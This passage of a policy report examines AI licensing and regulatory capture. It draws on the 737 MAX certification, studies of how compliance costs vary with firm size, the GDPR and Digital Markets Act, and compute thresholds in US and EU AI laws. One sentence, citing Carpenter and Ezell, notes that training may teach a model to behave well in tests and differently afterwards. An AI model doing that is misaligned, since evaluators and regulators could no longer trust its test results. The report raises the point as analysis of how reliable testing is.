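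The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In the original design, a reading from a single sensor could trigger it. During development Boeing made MCAS work at lower speeds too and gave it much more power over the aircraft, but officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of this. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After faulty sensor readings activated the system, one 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

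Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep the changes small. Airbus was already selling a more efficient aircraft, and airlines wanted a plane that their pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

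That admission complicates the usual description of the case as capture, because the FAA was a victim of Boeing's deception as well as a failed inspector. But a House committee investigation in 2020 found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing had also lobbied for wider delegation, and Congress granted it in a law signed weeks before the first crash. Together, this evidence comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture.

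The 737 also benefited from a form of grandfathering. The FAA certified the MAX as an amended version of a design first approved in 1967, so some parts could meet older standards. A newcomer with a new aircraft would have had to meet current standards throughout. An AI licence could create the same advantage if it let developers treat each new model as a small change to an approved one. Officials would have good reasons to allow this, since repeating every test wastes time, but only firms with an approved model could use the shortcut.

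*Certified Safe* bases its proposal for AI mainly on aircraft certification, citing a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the paper's publication. That record was impressive, though a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The figure also omits the two 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. Under the proposal, a developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and a test for each, and the regulator would check the results before release.

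### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of an approval agency for AI gained and then lost support in the White House during 2026. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order requiring AI models to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

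Others still want mandatory approval. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in October (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for an agency modelled on the FAA.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, told a G20 meeting in September that an FDA for AI would be "a disaster". IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) reports his argument that drugs and aircraft can take years to approve, while AI companies release new models every two months, so models would wait in a long queue. He also doubted that the young founders of Google and Meta could have handled such a process. Sacks was open to disclosure rules and audits. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that he would rely on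 product liability, meaning lawsuits after a product has caused harm.

His point about speed is serious. The FDA's target for an ordinary drug review is ten months, and at the pace he describes, a developer would release five newer models in that time. His point about founders is weaker, because a compute threshold would exempt two students with a new idea. His point applies better to a start-up that has just grown large enough to need approval.

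Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models an agency that knows less about a product than the firm does and judges it partly by how much testing the firm was willing to do. When testing is short, the agency is more likely to approve bad products from large firms, which can test cheaply, and to reject good products from small ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long. AI tests take days or weeks, while drug trials take years, so an AI regulator would probably be closer to the short case. The result is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on AI.

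### What a drug trial can measure

Approval helps only if the agency can tell safe products from dangerous ones. Carpenter and Ezell compare the conditions that let the FDA do this with those in frontier AI, and find large gaps:

| What the agency needs to know | New drug | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the product is | A molecule with a fixed formula | A model that users can retrain or connect to new tools |
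| What might go wrong | Mostly known harms, such as liver damage | Some known harms, and others that nobody has thought of |
| How likely harm is | A rate measured in many similar patients | A rate in tests that may not hold in ordinary use |
| Whether tests took place | Trials need registration, hospitals and patients | A developer can run tests privately and may not record them |

The problem in the third row is perhaps the hardest to fix. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure. If they resemble future patients, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the true risk is below about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose testers ask an AI model 3,000 times for help with a dangerous weapon, and it refuses every time. The same conclusion doesn't follow, because a determined user will keep looking for wording that the testers did not try, so the tests may not resemble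 later requests. Carpenter and Ezell add that training may teach a model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards.

Testers are also limited by what they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI tests to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. For that reason and others, they doubt that the conditions for effective approval of frontier AI exist yet, though they do not think the obstacles are permanent. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators had no power to block a new drug, and methods for testing drugs developed alongside the law over the following decades.

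Hacking may be an exception. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a test of hacking ability has a fairly objective answer, because testers can check whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploited it. Its author, who works for a prominent supporter of mandatory review, thinks the June order built most of what a compulsory system would need but left it voluntary. But the test measures what a model can do, while the harm depends on who uses it and how well the safeguards hold. A bank, for example, can use the same ability to find and repair flaws in its own software.

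So a regulator could already set a threshold for hacking ability, but declaring a model safe in general would be much harder. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes this objection to the phrase "proven safe" and adds that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech might violate the First Amendment.

Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may be easier to run in an industry with few firms, because the agency can keep track of them. If so, an AI regulator might come to prefer a concentrated industry simply because it is easier to supervise.

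Stern's results suggest that regulators could reduce the burden on newcomers by publishing tests before requiring anyone to pass them. This is harder for AI than for stents, because a developer can train a model to pass a published test without making it any safer. The June order avoids that problem by keeping the government's hacking tests classified, though it allows officials to share results with developers where appropriate. If such tests became compulsory, a company that had already taken several models through them would have a much better idea of what to expect than a new applicant.

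## Studies of how compliance costs vary with firm size

The most quoted figures on regulation and firm size come from *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (Crain and Crain, 2010), a report for the U.S. Small Business Administration. Crain and Crain estimated that in 2008 federal rules cost $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 employees and $7,755 in firms with 500 or more. They attributed the difference to fixed costs.

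### A disputed estimate

Their breakdown is less tidy than this explanation implies:

| Cost per employee, 2008 | Under 20 employees | 20 to 499 | 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic rules, such as tariffs and antitrust | $4,120 | $4,750 | $5,835 |
| Environmental rules | $4,101 | $1,294 | $883 |
| Tax paperwork | $1,584 | $760 | $517 |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | $781 | $650 | $520 |
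| All federal rules | $10,585 | $7,454 | $7,755 |

Medium-sized firms pay slightly less than the largest, and economic rules cost large firms more per employee than small ones.

Most of the controversy was about the economic rules, which account for more than 70 percent of the report's $1.75 trillion total. To estimate their cost, Crain and Crain used a World Bank index based on how businesspeople and experts rate the quality of each country's regulation. Comparing 25 developed countries, they estimated that one extra point on the index goes with 9.4 percent more GDP per person. The United States scored 1.579. They treated 2.5 as the score for minimal regulation, so the 0.921-point gap implied a loss of 8.7 percent of GDP, or $1.236 trillion.

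Aart Kraay, one of the economists who created the index, told the Crains that they had misread it. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* (2011) sets out his objections. The index measures how good regulation seems, not how light it is, and Sweden and Finland scored above the United States. It also has no maximum score. If the Crains had used Ireland, the top scorer in 2008, as their standard, their estimate would have been about $448 billion. The Congressional Research Service ran a similar regression with slightly different data and found no discernible effect of the index on GDP. The Crains replied that in practice the index does track the amount of regulation, and that 2.5 was the best approximation they had.

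This dispute over the total doesn't settle whether small or large firms pay more per employee. Without the economic rules, the gap would be wider, at $6,466 per employee for small firms and $1,920 for large ones.

The bigger problem for the AI debate is how Crain and Crain divided the costs between firms. They split the cost of economic rules mostly by each size group's share of payroll, after shifting the cost of rules that exempt small firms onto larger ones. This method can't show whether small firms bear a heavier burden, because it assumes that costs follow payroll. For workplace safety, they assumed that small firms pay 20 percent more per employee than medium-sized ones, and large firms 20 percent less. Only the environmental figures rest on a statistical estimate of economies of scale, in which a firm with 1 percent more employees spends 0.43 percent less per employee on controlling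 pollution. Environmental rules account for more than the whole gap between small and large firms. The headline comparison therefore largely reflects the cost of pollution control, which is a poor guide to the cost of testing AI models.

### Counting compliance work

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, avoided these assumptions by looking at what firms pay people to do. They identified which of the 19,636 occupational tasks in a government database involve complying with rules, estimated how much of each occupation's work those tasks make up, and applied the results to survey data on pay at about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. If a clinic pays a compliance officer $80,000 for work that is entirely regulatory and a nurse $70,000 for work that is 10 percent regulatory, it spends $87,000 on compliance by this method.

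The average firm spent 1.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance by a narrow definition, and 3.3 percent by a broad one that includes tax. The share rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, and then falls. At the peak it is about 47 percent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than in the largest. The share is therefore about 25 percent higher in the largest firms than in the smallest, whereas Crain and Crain reported that the smallest firms had the heavier burden.

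Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to rules that exempt small firms, and found no evidence that inspectors also treat those firms more leniently. The fall seems to come from economies of scale, because large firms can hand the work to specialists. The share of compliance work that specialists do almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. A similar pattern appears in 14 million job advertisements, in which medium-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

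The study covers wages and finds the same curve with or without a rough allowance for equipment. It leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules, products that firms abandoned, and fees to outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys, such fees make up only 3 to 9 percent of compliance spending, but small firms probably rely on outsiders more than large ones do, so omitting the fees would understate small firms' costs. The study also covers only existing firms, so its payroll data would not show the effect of a rule that stopped every new firm from starting.

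### The GDPR, a rule for nearly everyone

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts how firms collect, store and share personal data, and it applies to any firm that offers goods or services to people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Because the GDPR covers small firms as well as large ones, it is a good test of what happens without a threshold like those in AI proposals.

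Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use for advertising, audience measurement, video and similar services in *Privacy & market concentration* (2022). Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google's and Facebook's shares grew.

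A large vendor can gain market share without winning any customers if websites drop its smaller competitors. If 100 websites each use Google and one small vendor, Google has half of all the relationships between websites and vendors. If 30 of those sites then drop their small vendor, Google's share rises to 59 percent.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 percent higher. The rebound is hard to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years, so some of the rebound might have happened anyway, and the GDPR reached so many sites that Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have become less strict about compliance. The sudden drop in vendor use is stronger evidence of the GDPR's effect,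 because three-quarters of it came within two days of the deadline.

The GDPR also seems to have reduced the number of mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The apps that were never released were a greater loss, because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

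In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy. That estimate assumes the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps, but there was no unaffected group for comparison. New apps were already becoming scarcer in late 2017, which could be because developers were anticipating the law or for some other reason. Apple's store had a similar decline, so a change in Google's policies alone can't explain it. The study counts apps and does not show whether the largest developers gained.

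In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud-computing company for 2015 to 2021 to compare European firms with American firms in the same industry, leaving out multinationals. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than the American ones. Demirer and colleagues calculate that firms behaved as if the law had made data 22 percent more expensive, and that the increase was smaller for larger firms.

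Yet the law raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of most firms' spending. Demirer and colleagues counted only costs that grow with the amount of data. They left out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, which are the most likely to hurt small firms.

### How a general rule can favour the largest firms

A fixed cost can push small firms out of a market, but the GDPR studies suggest that large firms can also gain in other ways. A website that shares data with a careless vendor may be liable for what the vendor does. Checking 20 small vendors takes time, while Google presumably has lawyers and a reputation to protect. A cautious site might therefore drop small vendors even if they comply perfectly. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among vendors rose whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which implies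 that the websites, not their users, caused the rise.

The fines may have added to this caution. Websites with a few European visitors cut more vendors than websites with many, and Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A site that earns $100 million a year, including $2 million from Europe, could face a fine of $4 million, twice its annual European revenue.

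Exempting small AI developers from licensing would remove their compliance costs but might still leave them at a disadvantage. A hospital choosing between a licensed model and an exempt one may prefer the licensed model because the hospital's lawyers can defend that choice. The small developer would then lose business because of the licensing rule despite being exempt from it.

### Firms that stay below the line

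Exemptions for small firms also change how firms grow. Suppose a rule costs a firm €30,000 a year once it has 50 employees, and each extra employee would add €1,000 a year to profit. A firm with 49 employees that could profitably grow to 60 would gain €11,000 but pay €30,000, so it stays at 49. One that could grow to 100 would gain €51,000, so it grows despite the rule. Many firms therefore stay at 49 employees, and few have between 50 and 79. Economists call this "bunching" and can estimate the rule's cost from the width of the gap, since a gap of 30 employees at €1,000 each implies a cost of €30,000.

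This evidence has an advantage over asking firms what a rule costs them, because a firm that stays small gives up real profit to do so.

The standard example is France, where firms that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow stricter procedures for mass layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, which show far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages could not adjust fully and 1.3 percent if they could. Workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat and small firms gained.

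Supporters of AI thresholds would predict this, since the exempt firms benefited at the expense of the regulated ones. But Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, who studied the same thresholds in 2010, found much less bunching in social security records than in tax records, so some firms were probably under-reporting their staff rather than staying small.

The French rules may also have discouraged innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) that firms just below the 50-employee threshold were less likely to innovate, presumably because a successful innovation would push them over it. They estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by about 5 percent.

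American company law has a similar threshold. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's managers to assess its safeguards against false accounts and an outside auditor to check their assessment. Regulators let companies postpone compliance if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies above and below the threshold. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees and led companies to report earnings more cautiously. On balance, it reduced the market value of small companies, so investors seem to have thought the benefits were worth less than the cost.

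Some companies limited their growth to keep the exemption. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman reported in 2009 that exempt companies invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders than comparable firms. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) used bunching at several such thresholds to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost a typical American listed company 4.1 percent of its market value, but found that these costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies.

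### Banks near $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put stricter duties on American banks with more than $10 billion of assets, and still stricter ones on those with more than $50 billion. New York Community Bancorp kept its average assets just under $50 billion for several years, partly by selling loans. Many of the new costs are about the same at $51 billion as at $80 billion, so a bank that crosses the threshold has a reason to cross it by a wide margin, usually through a merger. A threshold meant to spare smaller firms can therefore encourage them to combine.

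*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimated the cost of Dodd-Frank from how banks bunched below its thresholds. The cost was substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. This is a reason to suspect that AI developers' forecasts of what a licence would cost them are also too high.

Banks approaching a regulatory threshold often have the strongest interest in where it is set. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee to raise the $50 billion threshold. His bank then had about $40 billion of assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but left the Federal Reserve some discretion over banks with more than $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with more than $200 billion of assets. In its review, the Federal Reserve primarily blamed the bank's managers,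 but also found that weaker rules and less assertive supervision after 2018 had contributed. The case shows how hard firms just below a threshold can press to raise it, but it does not prove capture, since the 2018 law had support from both parties and many small banks.

### The Digital Markets Act

The thresholds in these examples exempt small firms but still cover thousands of others. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies only to a few very large companies, so it is the closest existing case to an AI licence for the largest developers. The Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has either annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. In September 2023 the European Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.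 It added Booking, the travel company, in May 2024.

For example, gatekeepers must allow rival app stores on their phones and stop ranking their own services above competitors' in search results. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

Three of the first six companies went to court over their designation. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms and that its market value came mostly from China. The EU's General Court rejected this in July 2024, noting that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram. Meta contested the inclusion of Messenger and Marketplace, and Apple contested the treatment of its App Store. The Commission had already rejected Apple's claim that Safari was three different browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, of which only the phone version had enough users to count. Dividing a product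 into several to stay under a threshold is a kind of bunching, and a developer near a compute threshold could try something similar by describing one large training run as several smaller ones.

Some objections to designation succeeded. In February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing and Edge, although they had met the numerical thresholds. It ended Marketplace's designation in 2025 after its business users fell below 10,000.

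Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act differ greatly. The European Commission's 2020 impact assessment expected each gatekeeper to spend about €1.4 million a year. CCIA, a trade group whose members include several gatekeepers, later estimated roughly $200 million a year for each American company. Apple said in 2025 that it had spent hundreds of thousands of engineering hours on the law. Even 900,000 hours at $200 each would come to $180 million, less than 0.05 percent of Apple's revenue in its 2024 financial year.

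Fines and delays probably matter more to these companies than staff time. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers told customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, five months later in the EU than in the United States, and Apple cited the Act when it held back several iPhone features in Europe. Smaller competitors did not face this obstacle.

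The evidence on rivals is thin and comes mostly from companies with a stake in the outcome. After Apple began asking European iPhone users to choose a browser in March 2024, Aloha, a small browser company in Cyprus, reported a 250 percent increase in EU users in a month, though from a low base. Changes to Google's search results reduced clicks from its hotel listings to hotels' own websites by about 30 percent, according to Mirai, a company that sells booking software to hotels. Some of this traffic probably went to large travel sites such as Booking, which became a gatekeeper itself soon afterwards.

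Nobody has found that the Digital Markets Act increased the gatekeepers' market share in the way that followed the GDPR. Apple did not treat the Act as protection, and asked the EU to repeal it in 2025. But the Act requires gatekeepers to make room for competitors, which an AI safety licence would not do. The Act is therefore better evidence about who pays when a rule applies only to the largest firms than about whether smaller AI developers would gain from such a rule.

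## Which AI developers compute and spending thresholds cover

A law that exempts small AI developers needs a number to distinguish them from large ones. Most AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several also use a company's revenue, and one American bill uses its spending.

### How to count training compute

A developer can work out the number of operations in a training run from its hardware. Suppose it uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million.

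Another method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but well below the American one of 10^26.

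Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* why lawmakers chose to measure training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and capability is a rough guide to danger. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when a regulator may want to intervene. Very large runs also cost so much that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. But compute does not track every risk, and Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold only to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

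They also say that a regulator can verify the count afterwards, but it can do so only if it sees the developer's records. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, often has to infer compute from test scores because companies publish no details. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

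President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to use a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What each law covers

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Frontier" developers, who train a model above 10^26 operations; "large" ones also have over $500 million in annual revenue | All: publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
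| New York, RAISE Act | Same numbers, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, and large developers register | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Similar reports, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | Signed July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
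| EU, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25, which the Act presumes pose "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft and misuse | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| United States, FRONTIER Act | Three tiers, starting at 10^26 | Reports for all; a framework and audit for large developers; continuing outside assessment for very large ones | Introduced July 2026, not law |

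The two earlier state laws are nearly the same. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the main differences are that New York exempts universities' academic research and adds the register, while California protects whistleblowers. In these laws, a safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. The developer must then follow it. Neither law names specific tests that a model must pass.

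Illinois went further by requiring an outside audit. The auditor must be competent in frontier-model safety, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously and send monthly updates to those who do.

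New York requires large developers to register, in the sense of registration used for the professions. As with a licence, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current filing. They must file names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not evidence that the model is safe.

The EU has the lowest compute threshold, 10^25 operations, and no revenue test. A start-up that trains a model above that threshold comes under the same rules as Google.

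### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The proposed FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American attempt to sort AI developers by size. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

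The lowest tier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model, including information such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must also notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model.

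A developer counts as "large" if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit, and send the government regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework.

A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside assessor that the government licenses. Unlike the ordinary auditor, the IVO must judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. It decides this by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it must report at least every six months.

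The revenue threshold is low, at $50 million over three years. That is under $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the $500 million a year in the California and New York laws, so it is mainly the spending test that keeps small companies from being covered. Both figures include companies under common control, so a large technology company could not avoid coverage by training models in a small subsidiary. Spending on security and safety evaluation also counts, so a developer close to the $1 billion threshold would move slightly nearer to it by testing its models more carefully.

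Developers in all three tiers can train and release models without first getting permission. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier model, including one from the lowest tier, after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. This power is the closest the bill comes to a licence, because the government can withdraw permission. Unlike drug approval, it doesn't make newcomers wait before they can start selling.

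The new under secretary in charge could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years and try to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and no others. Because the thresholds could not be lowered, large developers could not persuade the agency to extend the rules to smaller rivals, which is one of the dangers that the dental board illustrated. The pressure would instead come from companies seeking a higher threshold, as Silicon Valley Bank did. If much smaller training runs became dangerous, only Congress could bring them under the law.

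The bill would also stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. If the bill passed, its tiers would largely replace the ones in those state laws.

### How many developers each threshold catches

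Epoch AI has identified 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, in a list whose newest entries date from mid-2025. They come from 12 developers, including companies that few people would call AI giants, such as Huawei, the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral. Only two of the 33 have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the second estimate speculative. Several of the newer models have no estimate, so the true number above 10^26 was probably higher, but the American threshold still covered very few companies.

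That is changing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030:

| Notable models above 10^26 | Slow growth | Median | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These figures count models rather than developers. The 12 developers on the mid-2025 list had nearly three models each on average, and at that ratio 30 models would belong to about 11 developers. This is only a rough guess, since the busiest companies may account for most of the new models. Still, it suggests that a 10^26 threshold no longer covers only two or three companies and may cover dozens by 2030.

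The financial thresholds then matter more. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This seems right for the top tier, which would probably include Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is less clearly right for the lowest tier, which has no financial threshold and will grow as more companies can afford a large enough training run.

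### Why coverage changes when the number stays the same

As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford training runs large enough to meet a fixed compute threshold. If the price of computation fell by 30 percent a year, the $140 million training run would cost about $48 million three years later.

More efficient training has the opposite effect on which models the law covers. When researchers reach the same ability with fewer operations, a model that would once have been over the threshold falls below it but is no less dangerous. Both changes are happening at once, so an old threshold can cover harmless models from modestly sized companies while missing some capable ones. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the harmless models but would not cover the capable ones it misses, while lowering it would cover even more harmless models.

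Distillation makes capable models even cheaper. A developer asks a large "teacher" model many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one such model from Meta's Llama. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, estimates that the final training run probably cost under $1,000, while all the research behind the model, at both companies, probably cost closer to $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts the original training run and later changes to the model, but does not mention the teacher's compute, so a distilled model could stay far below the 10^26 threshold. However, an order under the emergency power against one model also covers later models trained largely on its outputs.

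It is unclear whether the bill covers companies that only fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and uses another 10^22 to adapt it to legal work. The start-up has added only one thirty-thousandth of the original computation, but the bill counts both the original run and any fine-tuning, so the total exceeds 10^26 operations. One could read this as making the start-up a frontier developer, though the sponsors seem unlikely to want to regulate everyone who adapts a downloaded model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was clearer. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a regulated model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

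Developers now also do much of their computing after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, counts toward the American thresholds. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds them, although neither stage would alone. Computation used to answer customers does not count, so a developer can make a model below the threshold more capable by having it compute for longer before it answers.

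Developers could also bunch just below a compute threshold, as French firms did at 49 employees. A developer planning a training run of 10^26 operations could stop at 9.5 × 10^25 with very little loss in the model's ability, because performance improves slowly with compute. Staying below the threshold makes sense only for a company whose best model would be close to it, since a company that wants to train with ten times as much compute would fall too far behind its competitors.

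One alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. If the rule covered models within a factor of ten of the largest run, the number covered would stay manageable, at 11 models in 2030 in Epoch AI's median scenario. But Epoch AI also expects the largest run to grow 4.6-fold each year, so a model as big as today's largest would fall below the threshold after about 18 months, even if no one had learned to make it safe.

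The EU's fixed threshold has been slow to change. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and listed a review among its priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April it had still not committed to an update, with tens of models expected to pass the threshold within months. Mistral, a challenger to the American companies, was among the firms that stood to gain from a higher threshold. Both of its models on Epoch AI's list are between 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25, so even a modest increase would put them below it.

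### The case for counting revenue instead

Andreessen Horowitz would prefer to drop compute and training cost as tests. The firm invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in exempting them. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) present its argument in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*.

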